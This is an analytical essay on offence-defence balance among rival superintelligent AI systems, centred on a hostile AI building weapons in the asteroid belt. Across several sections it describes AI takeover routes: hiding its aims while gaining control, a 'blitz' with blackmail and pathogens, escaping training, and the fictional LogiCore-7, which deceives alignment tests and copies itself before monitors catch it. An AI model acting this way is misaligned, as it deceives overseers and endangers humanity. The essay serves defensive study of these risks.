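# Attack, defence and control of space among rival superintelligent AI systems

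## What the offence–defence balance is and why space enters it

The offence–defence balance measures how hard it is to attack compared with defending. Scholars of war developed the idea for armies and borders. Writers on AI safety now apply it to hypothetical conflicts among rival superintelligences, which are AI systems far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

Suppose a superintelligent AI system hostile to people has reached the asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, where it mines rock and metal and builds solar collectors, factories and more mining machines. Companies, police forces and armies on Earth have their own superintelligences. These obey their owners and are good at stopping cyberattacks, sabotage and engineered diseases, but nobody has authorised them to operate in deep space. The hostile system can therefore build undisturbed, and it may eventually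 have a weapon that the systems guarding Earth cannot stop. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, an undated forum post, considers a similar situation and concludes that defenders who stay on Earth would probably lose. Whether they would depends partly on how many resources an attacker needs to get past a defender, and partly on how many resources each side has.

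### What the phrase measures

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) treat a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis as the foundation of the subject. Jervis wrote about the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own safety makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm as well, even if no government wants a war. The dilemma is worst when offence has the advantage, by which Jervis meant that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can make itself much safer while making others only slightly less safe, and several states can do so at once.

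Jervis split the offence–defence balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb an attack. Later writers added other measures, and the term now covers at least four, which can change independently.

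The offence–defence balance usually means the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. Garfinkel and Dafoe quote an example from the security scholar Sean Lynn-Jones, in which an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, so the balance is 3:1. A higher ratio favours the defender.

Another measure is the probability that an attack succeeds when both sides' resources are fixed. The choice of measure matters when a single failure is fatal. A defence that stops 99% of attacks has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of failing at least once against a hundred independent attempts. An attacker with the resources for many attempts may not be deterred by the low odds of each one.

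Speed is a third sense, and it has become prominent in writing on AI. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two AI systems in which the leader prepares an attack and the follower prepares a defence. Let AT be the time the attack takes to plan and carry out, DT the time the defence takes, and LT the follower's lag behind the leader. The attack succeeds if

AT < LT + DT.

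The defender must therefore be faster than the attacker to make up the lag. In this model, money and distance matter only through their effect on time. 80,000 Hours points out, for example, that a defender in space has time to respond to a projectile slower than light.

The last concept is the incentive to strike first, the subject of Jervis's second question. Garfinkel and Dafoe follow the security scholars Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann in treating it separately. It can favour attack even when cost favours defence. Two rivals who both know that good defences are cheap may each still be tempted to attack before the other has finished building them.

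### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

A fixed ratio such as 3:1 implies that scale doesn't matter. If an attacker spending $3 million can defeat a defender spending $1 million, then one spending $6 million can defeat one spending $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that scale often does matter. They model conflict with a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. In this model, the balance can change as A and D grow together.

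Their simplest example concerns zero-days, software flaws that attackers can exploit because the makers and users of the software do not know about them. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D of them at random and repairs those. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. Take a system with ten flaws and two sides that make equal efforts. If each finds one flaw, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. At nine each it is back to 0.9, and at ten it is zero. The cost ratio follows the same path. To expect one usable flaw, an attacker needs about 1.1 times the defender's effort when the defender has found one flaw, only 0.4 times when the defender has found five, and 1.1 times again when the defender has found nine. Once the defender has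 found all ten, no effort is enough.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and find it in ground invasions too. A small defending army leaves gaps along the front, and the attacker can mass its troops at one of them. A large enough army fills the whole front, and because defenders fight from cover, an attacker who can only match them at each point fails everywhere. The pattern appears when a defender can hold any point it covers fully and eventually has enough resources to cover every point.

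Missile defence is probably an exception to this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model in which each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile and each surviving missile has a probability Q of hitting the target. The expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where A and D are now the numbers of missiles and interceptors. If each missile faces one interceptor, interceptors succeed 80% of the time and every surviving missile hits, ten missiles produce an average of two hits and a thousand produce two hundred. More spending on both sides therefore means more damage, and it never begins to favour the defender unless interceptors can form something like a solid wall around the target. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that they can, because interceptors packed that densely would interfere with one another.

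Bombardment of Earth from deep space looks more like the missile case than the software case, though only loosely. Garfinkel and Dafoe mainly ask what happens when both sides grow in step. If a hostile system is in the asteroid belt and its opponents are confined to Earth, the hostile system may keep growing after its opponents have stopped, a situation none of these examples covers.

### Two doubts about the concept

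The first essay in The Course Correct's series on misconceptions about the offence–defence balance argues that there is no single such balance. In its example, Countryland wants half the territory of its mountainous neighbour, Nationplace, and attacking costs three times as much as defending, a balance of 3:1. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, the defenders must spread their forces more thinly and the balance falls to 1:1. Against a third country with an exposed coast, it is 1:2. If Nationplace can attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland must spend on defence, the same pair of countries also has a second balance of 1:6. Multiplying this by the original 3:1 gives 1:2, which the essay interprets to mean that both sides would rather attack than defend, even though Nationplace is well protected.

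Defences can also move danger elsewhere. In the same essay, Countryland walls off its borders. This makes an attack easier for the third country, which owns a contagious biological weapon, because it no longer has to fear that the disease will spread back to its own people.

The objection is sound, within limits. The multiplied figure is a rough index at best, but a ratio means little without specifying who is attacking whom, and for what purpose. The aim matters a great deal in a conflict with AI. An attacker that wants to rule Earth has to keep people, or at least buildings and machines, intact, so it may need far more resources than one content to kill everyone.

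Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, argue that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in just one field and winning there is enough to take over, which they call the single domain theorem. Good defences against hacking and disease, for example, would not help against an asteroid. Having many balances instead of one may therefore make things worse for the defender, who needs an acceptable result in every field that could prove fatal.

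The other doubt is historical. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues that predictions of sudden offensive advantage have a poor record. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no visible change in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although weapons advanced from swords to nuclear bombs. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that technology that makes attack easier gives nobody a clear lead because every attacker is also a defender. Invaders must hold what they conquer, and hackers must protect their own machines.

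Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that war deaths do not measure the balance, because strong defences can produce long wars with heavy losses, as in the First World War. Territory might be a better guide, and it has become more concentrated. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, far more than any four political units could have held 100,000 years ago. Cullen also argues that a brief offensive advantage is enough to destroy a society, as has happened to many, even if the conquerors later meet stronger defences.

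Cullen's most important argument here is that AI may be an exception to the rule that attackers must also defend themselves. A system that needs no air could make the atmosphere unbreathable without endangering itself. Cullen's fourth argument is that the worst wars are becoming deadlier. The commenter Vasco Grilo objected that a few extreme wars cannot establish a trend, and Cullen later wrote that the exchange had moved the assessment significantly towards Grilo's view.

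Cullen seems to have the stronger argument about the statistics. A stable average over six centuries is compatible with the complete destruction of particular groups, and the worry here is that humanity will be one of them. Human wars are also a poor guide because the two sides shared a planet, needed the same food and air, and drew on resources that rarely differed by more than a few orders of magnitude. Tabarrok's explanation deserves more weight than the graph. A hostile system in the asteroid belt would have its own mines, factories and collectors, and would have to defend them if its rivals could reach them.

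### One superintelligence or several

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future, and multipolar if several do, whether they cooperate or compete. The terms can also be applied to the systems' owners. In a multipolar outcome, several systems or owners have real power and none can dictate to the rest. The outcome stops being multipolar if one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all the others combined.

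In the model, a successful early attack produces a unipolar outcome, and a defence completed in time preserves a multipolar one. An illustrative example assumes that the lag is probably months, while attack and defence each take days. The probabilities assigned on that basis imply at least a 92% chance of a unipolar outcome. The model includes only two systems, assumes that a completed defence always works, and leaves out bargaining, so this figure illustrates how the model works and is not a forecast.

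Many developers now compete in AI, and the gaps between them are months long. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

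If lags of that length persisted, the outcome would depend on how long an attack takes. A cyberattack that needed only days would be over before the followers caught up. An attack that first required building an industry in the asteroid belt might take years, which would give several rivals time to respond. But if a defender's owners never authorise it to act in space, and nothing it can build on Earth would suffice, then DT in the model has no upper limit and even a very slow attack succeeds.

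That possibility arises from what obedience means for an AI system. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its users want. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* he adds that an aligned system can still make mistakes. The definition also does not require those wishes to be kind or wise. An intent-aligned system whose owners want it to stay on Earth will try to stay there, even if it has concluded that the asteroid belt would be useful.

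Otto and SammyDMartin use "defensive AI" to mean an intent-aligned system that a human institution uses to stop hostile ones. An offensive AI tries to seize control or cause mass harm. It may pursue its own goals or faithfully serve a person who wants power, so solving technical alignment would not remove the threat. Otto and SammyDMartin stress that defensive AIs are more constrained. Their owners are liable for what they do, so they have to keep within the law, and an AI police force, for example, could act only on its own state's territory. An offensive AI can steal money, break into computers and leave for space without permission. Defenders also have advantages, including public trust, legal access to money and the cooperation of governments, but these are worth most on Earth.

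### The energy at stake

Energy gives a rough measure of how much industry, computing and weaponry a superintelligence could support, and Earth receives very little of the Sun's output. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. Earth intercepts the sunlight crossing a disc of radius R, about 6,370 kilometres, at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres. Its share is therefore πR²/(4πd²), or about one part in 2.2 billion, which comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Human civilisation uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts from all sources, roughly 1/8,500 of the power in the sunlight that reaches Earth.

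Reactors would give a civilisation on Earth power that does not come from sunlight, but its power use would still be limited, because nearly all the power machines use ends up as heat. Releasing even 1% as much power as arrives in sunlight, about 85 times present human use, would warm the surface by roughly 1°C before climate feedbacks. Defenders who wanted to keep Earth habitable would have to stop increasing their power use there near that level, or move their industry off the planet.

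An attacker in space has no such ceiling. The usual example of what it might build is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting a star. A swarm is useful from the first collector onwards and can grow piece by piece. To gather as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, perfectly efficient collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would need a total area equal to Earth's disc, about 130 million square kilometres. Assuming they weighed one kilogram per square metre, their mass would be about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ kilograms. The asteroid belt contains more than ten million times that. Sunlight in the belt is about a seventh as strong, so collectors there would need about seven times the area, but the belt would still contain more than a million times their mass.

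Launching such a structure from Earth would be infeasible, so the idea depends on self-replicating industry, meaning machines that mine, manufacture and build more machines like themselves without human labour. Nobody has yet built such an industry, but it would grow like a population, with each generation of machines helping to build the next. The time it takes to double in size is its doubling time, and estimates of how short that could be differ widely.

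The cost of attack relative to defence determines how large a power disadvantage defenders can withstand. The following comparison assumes that each side's spending is proportional to its power supply and that the cost ratio stays the same at every scale, though Garfinkel and Dafoe's results give reason to doubt the second assumption. Defenders who somehow used all the sunlight falling on Earth would be safe from a swarm that gathered ten times as much if attack cost more than ten times as much as defence. If the swarm captured the Sun's whole output, attack would have to cost more than two billion times as much.

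## The case that defenders who stay on Earth will lose

The sunlight and raw materials beyond Earth give an attacker an advantage only if the attacker uses them and the defenders don't. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* gives reasons to expect that. Its author calls it a quick draft, written after a few hours' thought, but it sets out the case in a form that is easy to test. The argument has four premises:

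1. Several superintelligent systems exist at once, for example because nobody has carried out a pivotal act, a decisive step by the first capable AI or its owners that stops anyone else from building a dangerous rival.
2. The defensive systems obey people who do not effectively colonise space.
3. An offensive system escapes into space.
4. That system can turn the resources it finds there into a decisive weapon.

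If all four hold, offence beats defence, and human extinction may follow.

The people who control the defensive systems may oppose expansion into space or lack the mandate for it. The post's examples of a decisive weapon are a laser with a beam wider than Earth and a large space rock steered into the planet. The author thinks defenders on Earth could neither stop such an attack nor recover from it.

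The argument depends heavily on what "decisive" means. If a decisive weapon is by definition one that defenders on Earth cannot stop, offence wins by definition, and the only dispute is whether anyone could build one. If it only means a very large weapon, the argument has a gap, because a large weapon can still fail. The argument also needs all four premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41%, which is alarming for extinction but far from certain.

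### How much defenders would have to hold

The post generalises the argument into what it calls the minimum viable defense theorem. If mobilising resources can give someone a decisive strategic advantage, defenders must mobilise enough resources to beat any weapon that someone else could build from the rest.

A little algebra shows what this demands. Let R be all the resources that anyone could put to use in time, and D the part that the defenders mobilise. In the worst case, the attacker gets everything else, R − D. Suppose the attacker must spend c times as much as the defenders to defeat them. The defence then holds if c × D is at least R − D, which means that the defenders' share must satisfy

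D/R ≥ 1/(1 + c).

If attack takes as many resources as defence, the defenders need half of the total. If it takes three times as many, they need a quarter, and if it takes ten times as many, they need one eleventh. Under this rule, defenders don't need to take the whole solar system. The share they need depends on this ratio, c, which the post does not estimate and which may change as both sides grow.

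The rule is not a theorem in the mathematical sense, because the post does not prove it or define what it means to mobilise a resource or to win. Taken literally, the rule also has a counterexample. Defenders could own almost nothing in the asteroid belt but watch all of it, and wreck any unauthorised factory while it is still small. They would be safe despite leaving nearly all the resources unused.

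Replacing "mobilise" with "hold" fixes the rule. Defenders hold space if they control enough of it that nobody else can build a decisive weapon there, either by using the material themselves or by keeping others away from it. But the rule is then close to a truism, since it amounts to saying that defenders are safe only if they can prevent every fatal attack. It is still useful for planning. Military planners usually measure themselves against the forces their enemies have now, whereas under this rule they would count what an enemy could build from unguarded resources.

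### The version about undiscovered science

The post applies the same reasoning to knowledge. If weaponising new science can produce a decisive strategic advantage, defenders must discover and weaponise enough of it to withstand anything an attacker could make from science the defenders haven't discovered.

This condition is much harder to apply. Astronomers can measure the Sun's output and estimate the mass of the asteroid belt, so defenders can work out how much energy and material they are leaving to others. But nobody can list undiscovered weapons, so a defender would never know that it had done enough research. The condition may be impossible to meet, because some discovery might allow a weapon that has no counter. A defender who found it first could threaten retaliation or try to keep the method secret, but still could not stop the weapon if a rival used it. The research also creates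 risks, because a rival can steal a weapon that defenders invented only to study it.

Some developers intend to meet part of the condition. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants powerful aligned AI to secure infrastructure, to protect against rogue agents as they act and "to invent entirely new protective measures". That aim is narrower than the post's rule, which requires enough new science to be ready for every weapon that anyone might invent.

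If science has an end, the problem might eventually go away, because once both sides had discovered everything useful, neither could surprise the other with a new invention. The contest would then depend on resources and position. The danger would come before that point, when one side could be years ahead.

### Layered defence and the single domain theorem

Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, writing as Otto and SammyDMartin, had examined the same contest on Earth in July 2025. Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to inform public debate about AI, and Martin researches AI governance. Their study describes two ways an AI might try to take over.

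In the slower scenario, people deploy the AI widely, and it hides its aims while becoming part of the economy and perhaps of government and the armed forces. It gains control of factories and robots, and strikes once it can overwhelm resistance quickly, perhaps with an engineered disease. In the faster scenario, which the study calls a "blitz", a less capable system attacks during or soon after its development. It may be superhuman at hacking but only about as good as a person at long-term planning, so it uses what already exists. It might attack power grids and banks, get someone to make a known pathogen, or blackmail people for money, hoping to survive in the chaos and gather resources. This gamble could make sense to a system that expected its developers to delete it. The AI might also attack because it wants much less than control of the world, or because it overestimates its chances.

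A hostile system in the asteroid belt would resemble the slower scenario, except that, unlike an AI on Earth, it would have no people nearby to deceive while it gathered strength. It might have used a blitz to leave Earth, since a few weeks of chaos could be enough to hide an unauthorised launch.

Otto and SammyDMartin propose to meet these threats with layers of imperfect defence. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because every layer has holes but a threat gets through only if the holes line up. Some layers protect particular fields, such as public health and computer networks. Others test and monitor the AI systems, or help officials make good decisions in a crisis.

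A fictional example shows how later layers of defence would catch an AI that alignment tests had missed. LogiCore-7, an AI that manages logistics for a group of companies, passes every alignment test although it secretly seeks more control over its network. It hides copies of itself in other systems and breaks into the controls of partner warehouses. Security software detects unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor detects that the system is using far more computing power than its job requires. Officials connect the two warnings with the help of AI advisers, and human operators cut the servers off in time. Each step of this rescue relies on access to the machines that LogiCore-7 runs on, and nobody would have such access to a computer in the asteroid belt.

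Even on Earth, the single domain theorem applies to the layers, so one decisive win defeats the whole defence. In the study's hypothetical example, an AI escapes from training and persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It fires the weapon and threatens to fire it again unless people obey.

The single domain theorem, unlike the rule about resources, has a simple mathematical basis. If an attacker can try several fields and success in any of them is fatal, the defence is at least as likely to fail as its weakest part. If each of five fields has an independent 1% chance of failure, the total risk is about 5%. If one of them instead has a 50% chance of failure, the total rises to about 52%, and eliminating the risk in the other four would only reduce it to 50%.

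Layers of defence help when an attack has to pass through several of them. Three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts let through one attempt in a thousand, and a fourth such barrier offsets a tenfold increase in the number of attempts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) studies the harder case of cyberattackers who vary their attempts or learn from their successes and failures. Even then, small increases in the number or quality of defences can make up for very large increases in the scale of attack. The single domain theorem therefore doesn't justify giving up on a dangerous field, because defenders can add layers within it. But defenders with nothing beyond Earth have few or no layers to stop an attacker in the belt from finishing its weapon.

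*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, Barten's commentary of November 2025, applies this point to a paper by the think tank RAND, which proposes that practical safeguards could hold against a superintelligence, however clever. The candidates include cryptography and air gaps, which keep important computers off every outside network. Barten objects that the Stuxnet computer worm has already crossed an air gap and that people can be talked into revealing secrets. Barten is more hopeful about RAND's proposal to make an attacker persuade several people in turn, because each additional person lowers the attacker's chance of success. But Barten adds that no amount of cryptography would stop an AI that weaponised new science, as people did with the atomic bomb, or one that colonised a nearby region of space and sent a large object towards Earth.

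In the study, Otto and SammyDMartin rate the balance field by field and call the ratings speculative. They judge that biology now strongly favours attackers, that cybersecurity moderately favours them, and that the balance in physical defence depends on the circumstances. They do not rate space. The cybersecurity rating depends partly on how well organisations work, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* makes clear. AI can help defenders find software flaws, but this improves their position only if they can fix the flaws and distribute the fixes. The space argument involves a similar difficulty, since the defenders' AI may identify the right response while its owners fail to act.

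The study also applies the rule about unused resources to Earth, where aligned AI systems could fill the important sectors of the economy and leave hostile ones without resources. Otto and SammyDMartin doubt that this would work, because law-abiding systems cannot fill illegal niches such as theft, and because a takeover might require very little money. The second doubt also applies in space, because if a small share of the asteroid belt is enough to build a decisive weapon, defenders have to control nearly all of it.

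Otto and SammyDMartin conclude that the offence–defence balance remains uncertain, so a world with many AI systems could face an existential threat even after researchers solve alignment. Their conclusion is weaker than the space post's but better supported. Barten has since called for collaborators on the subject, as part of a project to find out which threats AI researchers agree on.

### Why the most ruthless might move first

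Some owners might let their AI expand into space, in which case the argument needs another reason to expect the attacker to get there first. Seth Herd, a former cognitive neuroscientist who now works on alignment, gives one in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*

Herd expects the first powerful AI systems to take orders from the people who run them. Those people probably won't carry out a pivotal act, because they may lack the nerve and a failed attempt could start a nuclear war. The number of AI systems that can improve themselves therefore grows until somebody tells one to hide, gather strength and take over. It could set up self-replicating factories in a remote place or underground or, if that was not safe enough, as far from Earth as necessary. There it would make itself more intelligent and develop new weapons until one worked. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which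 each player does best by attacking, although all would be better off if nobody did. The players meet only once, so nobody can punish an attack afterwards, and their number keeps growing.

In the discussion below the post, Herd argued that the winner would probably be the worst of the rivals. A ruthless actor would start growing first, because decent people in charge of a powerful AI would hesitate to turn the Moon into a military-industrial base, let alone Earth.

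A commenter replied that both sides can grow exponentially. The commenter argued that defenders begin with far more resources than someone working in secret, and keep that advantage if everyone's industry grows at the same rate. Herd welcomed this as a clarification and answered that the real concern was timing. Herd also thought that physics favours attack, because releasing a lot of energy is easier than building something that can withstand it, but concluded that the true balance between attack and defence is unknown.

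Both could be right, because the advantage of a head start depends on how fast industry doubles. If two industries have the same doubling time T and one starts earlier by a period H, the early starter gains a factor of 2^(H/T). A one-year head start therefore multiplies its relative size by 4,096 if the doubling time is one month, but by only about 1.15 if it is five years. Latecomers can cancel the advantage by starting with a larger industry, and companies and governments together could probably launch far more machinery than a fugitive AI could. Herd's argument is therefore strong if space industry can double in weeks or months, and weak if it takes years.

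Another commenter found a contradiction in the scenario. If the first to attack wins, the first AI should be able to carry out a pivotal act, and if a pivotal act is too hard, later attackers should fail too. The reply was that a pivotal act might be possible but very bloody, so scrupulous owners would put it off and someone worse might eventually do it. This removes the contradiction only if the scrupulous owners keep waiting after the danger has become plain.

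Herd does not think this outcome is inevitable. A few governments with such systems might coexist for a time, as the nine nuclear powers have so far, but not indefinitely without some new way of coordinating. Herd's main hope is that leaders who have talked to a superhuman AI will see the danger and agree on a worldwide moratorium.

### What the argument takes for granted

The space post skips over several points where events could go differently between a hostile AI's escape and the end of humanity.

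The first assumption is that nobody stops the attacker from leaving Earth. A program alone cannot mine an asteroid, so the attacker must get robots, tools and a power source off the planet, and few organisations can launch them. Barten raises a more general objection, that intelligence needs society's help to become powerful and society will help only an intelligence that shares its aims. Barten adds that this is less reassuring when a laboratory or a government takes part in the takeover.

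Escape from Earth may also become easier. Engelsberg Ideas' *Space and AI* describes plans by several American and Chinese firms for large computing platforms in orbit. A hostile AI could copy itself to one over a radio link, without a rocket of its own. It would still need mining and manufacturing machines, which a data centre does not have, so controlling launches and space-based industrial robots would matter more than controlling computing in space.

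The same plans cast doubt on the premise that human institutions will stay on Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges that rapid technological progress could bring. If companies and states did race for the asteroids, their AI systems would not be confined to Earth. They might still leave most of the belt unguarded, because a mining company has no reason to patrol rocks it doesn't intend to mine.

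The argument also assumes that defenders either don't notice the build-up or don't respond to it. A small factory would be easy to hide, but a large industry needs large solar collectors. To gather as much power in the asteroid belt as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, an attacker would need about 900 million square kilometres of collectors, about 1,300 times the area of the disc of Ceres, the largest body in the belt. Astronomers already find asteroids a kilometre across there. An installation that started at that size would have to double about thirty times to reach the full area. Defenders who recognised it at the start would have two and a half years of warning if it doubled every month, but only a month if it doubled every day. An attacker could shorten the warning by scattering its collectors in pieces too small to see. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* predicts that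 wars between galaxies would be highly visible, but defenders on Earth would need to see an attacker's preparations.

Seeing the weapon helps defenders only if they can reach it. A commenter on the space post noted that even tiny debris can destroy satellites. A projectile from Earth might wreck a thin, very wide laser structure for a small fraction of what the structure cost to build, so the commenter expected Earth to have the advantage until the attacker's much larger energy supply began to matter. The post's author largely agreed, but replied that an AI could build its weapon further out. Distance gives the attacker more time to react to a projectile, but it also weakens the sunlight and makes a beam harder to focus on Earth. The physics of such weapons and the record of anti-satellite tests in Earth orbit are the best evidence on this point.

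For defenders to lose, they must also be unable to catch up once they have been alerted. In *All of kokotajlod's Comments + Replies*, the forum user kokotajlod calculates that a colony of a billion kilograms would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴, or about 47 doublings, to dismantle the planet Mercury. At one doubling a month, that would take roughly four years, ignoring limits such as waste heat. Governments can change a mandate quickly in an emergency, as they often do in war, but at this pace six months of debate would leave them facing an industry 64 times larger. Whether they could still win depends on how fast such an industry could double, how quickly institutions would act, and whether the attacker could by then shoot down whatever they launched.

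Finally, defeat would lead to extinction only if the attacker were willing to kill everyone. A dictator who wanted subjects would do better to threaten people with the weapon than to use it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* considers an AI that kills 1% of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission. People would then have lost control of their future, but most would be alive. An AI with its own goals might have no use for subjects, and with most of the Sun's energy it might not need Earth either. It could still have a reason to attack, because people on Earth might one day build a rival superintelligence.

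## The case that space favours the defender

Defenders in space may not have to withstand a blow, because targets can move, defenders can push incoming weapons off course, and long distances allow time for both. Herd's view that physics favours attack assumes that they do have to withstand it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the case for defence on these points in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* in November 2025, and Rob Wiblin presented it to a wider audience for 80,000 Hours in 2026.

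Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which is about 2.5 million light-years away. Each galaxy belongs to a civilisation that uses most of the galaxy's energy. Millidge assumes that the two sides are equal to within about a factor of ten, that both have already invented everything useful, and that nothing travels faster than light. Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender, and more than it could gain by winning. Millidge is not a physicist and warns of possible mistakes. The argument does contain some, but they matter less than the assumptions that the sides are equal and that the defender has had time to prepare.

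### Lasers that arrive without warning

No signal can travel faster than a laser beam to warn its target, and intergalactic space is so empty that it absorbs almost none of the light. Millidge supposes that an attacker could combine beams from collectors around many stars to deliver 10³⁵ watts, about 260 million times the Sun's output, to a spot a few hundred kilometres across.

Pulling all of Earth's matter apart for good would take about 2 × 10³² joules. At 10³⁵ watts, that takes

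2 × 10³² / 10³⁵ = 0.002 seconds.

Millidge's figure is ten microseconds and Wiblin's is "a few microseconds". Both are at least 200 times too short, though nobody on Earth would notice the difference.

The mistake about the size of the laser is more serious. Even a perfect beam spreads as it travels, an effect called diffraction. The radius r of the spot it makes is roughly

r ≈ 1.22 × λ × L / D,

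where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the aperture, the mirror or array that sends out the beam. Take a wavelength of one micrometre (10⁻⁶ metres), a distance of 2.4 × 10²² metres and a spot 100 kilometres (10⁵ metres) in radius. The aperture must then be

D ≈ 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ × 2.4 × 10²² / 10⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹¹ metres,

or about two astronomical units, an astronomical unit being the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge writes of apertures thousands of kilometres across. A beam from a 1,000-kilometre mirror would spread to a radius of about 29 million kilometres, 75 times the distance to the Moon. Oddly, Millidge gets the same physics right for telescopes, estimating that it would take an array about 100 astronomical units wide to see a one-kilometre detail in Andromeda.

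A Dyson swarm at Earth's distance from its star would be two astronomical units wide, so a galaxy-wide civilisation would already have structures of the right size. The hard part would be keeping the light from every element in phase to within a fraction of a micrometre across 300 million kilometres. The correction therefore makes the laser much harder to build, but doesn't rule it out.

Aiming is a bigger problem for the attacker. Gunners in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there, so the information they used to aim it is five million years old when it arrives. They can predict where stars and planets will be by then, but not where a habitat with an engine will be. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second just after the light left would be about 1,000 astronomical units from its expected position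 when the beam arrived, ignoring the pull of other bodies.

The attacker could widen the beam to cover the whole region where the habitat might be. Millidge thinks this would weaken the beam so much that it would only moderately warm the habitat, but that depends on how far the habitat could have strayed. Spread over a disc 1,000 astronomical units in radius, 10³⁵ watts would still be more than 900 times as intense as sunlight at Earth, enough to destroy most machines. If the habitat had changed its speed by 100 metres per second, the disc would have to be 100 times wider, and the light would be 10,000 times weaker, about a tenth as strong as sunlight at Earth. That change in speed would use about 1% of the habitat's mass as propellant, at an exhaust speed of ten kilometres per second. Moving at random therefore protects habitats against lasers, as long as they move faster than walking pace.

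### Projectiles that defenders can push aside

Millidge's second weapon is a projectile moving at a large fraction of the speed of light, which needs no explosive. Unlike a beam, it can carry sensors and engines, find its target on the way and steer towards it. In *MAD with aliens?*, a study of deterrence between civilisations around different stars, Korhonen (2013) calculates that each tonne moving at 99% of the speed of light would carry as much energy as 131 billion tonnes of TNT, about twenty times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

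A projectile travels slower than light, so defenders can see it before it arrives. At 90% of the speed of light, it takes about 2.78 million years to reach the Milky Way from Andromeda. Light from the launch takes 2.5 million years, which gives defenders roughly 278,000 years of warning (Millidge's figure is 250,000). Defenders who miss the launch might still have decades or centuries if they spot the projectile as it enters their galaxy.

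Defenders don't have to destroy an incoming projectile, because a small push sideways will make it miss. Suppose a projectile is heading for Earth at 90% of the speed of light, and defenders first see it by light that left it one light-year away. When that light reaches them, the projectile is 41 days from impact. A laser beam fired at once meets it 19 days later, about 21 days before impact. To miss Earth, the projectile has to drift about 6,400 kilometres sideways in that time, which takes a sideways speed of 3.5 metres per second.

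Light exerts pressure, so laser stations off to one side could push a projectile off course. Making it miss would take about 2.4 × 10⁹ joules of light per kilogram, while the attacker would have used about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules to accelerate each kilogram, some fifty million times as much. A projectile with engines would correct a push this small, so the defenders must either push harder than its engines can or burn out its sensors. If it could correct a sideways push of up to one kilometre per second, the attacker would still have used more than a hundred thousand times as much energy as the defenders needed to overcome its engines. These figures count only light that hits the projectile. Much of the light would miss, but the defenders could waste a great deal of it and still use less energy than the attacker.

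An attacker can shorten the defender's warning by launching faster projectiles. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a vessel so close to the speed of light that its clocks run about ten thousand times slow. Light that leaves the vessel a light-year from its target arrives only 0.15 seconds before the vessel does. Over the whole distance from Andromeda, the warning would shrink from 278,000 years to less than five days. But each kilogram would need nearly 8,000 times as much energy as at 90% of the speed of light, and the vessel could hardly steer. If it accelerated sideways about as fast as a falling object does on Earth, its path would shift by less than 50,000 kilometres in its last year of flight. A target could move further than that by changing its speed by two metres per second at the start of that year, so very fast projectiles, much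 like lasers, can miss a target that changes its motion after they are launched.

They might also be conspicuous. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, calculate that such craft would hit dust with destructive force and scatter the faint microwave radiation that fills the universe, perhaps enough for distant telescopes to detect them. But the scattered radiation travels at the speed of light, so it can't lengthen the warning beyond those few days.

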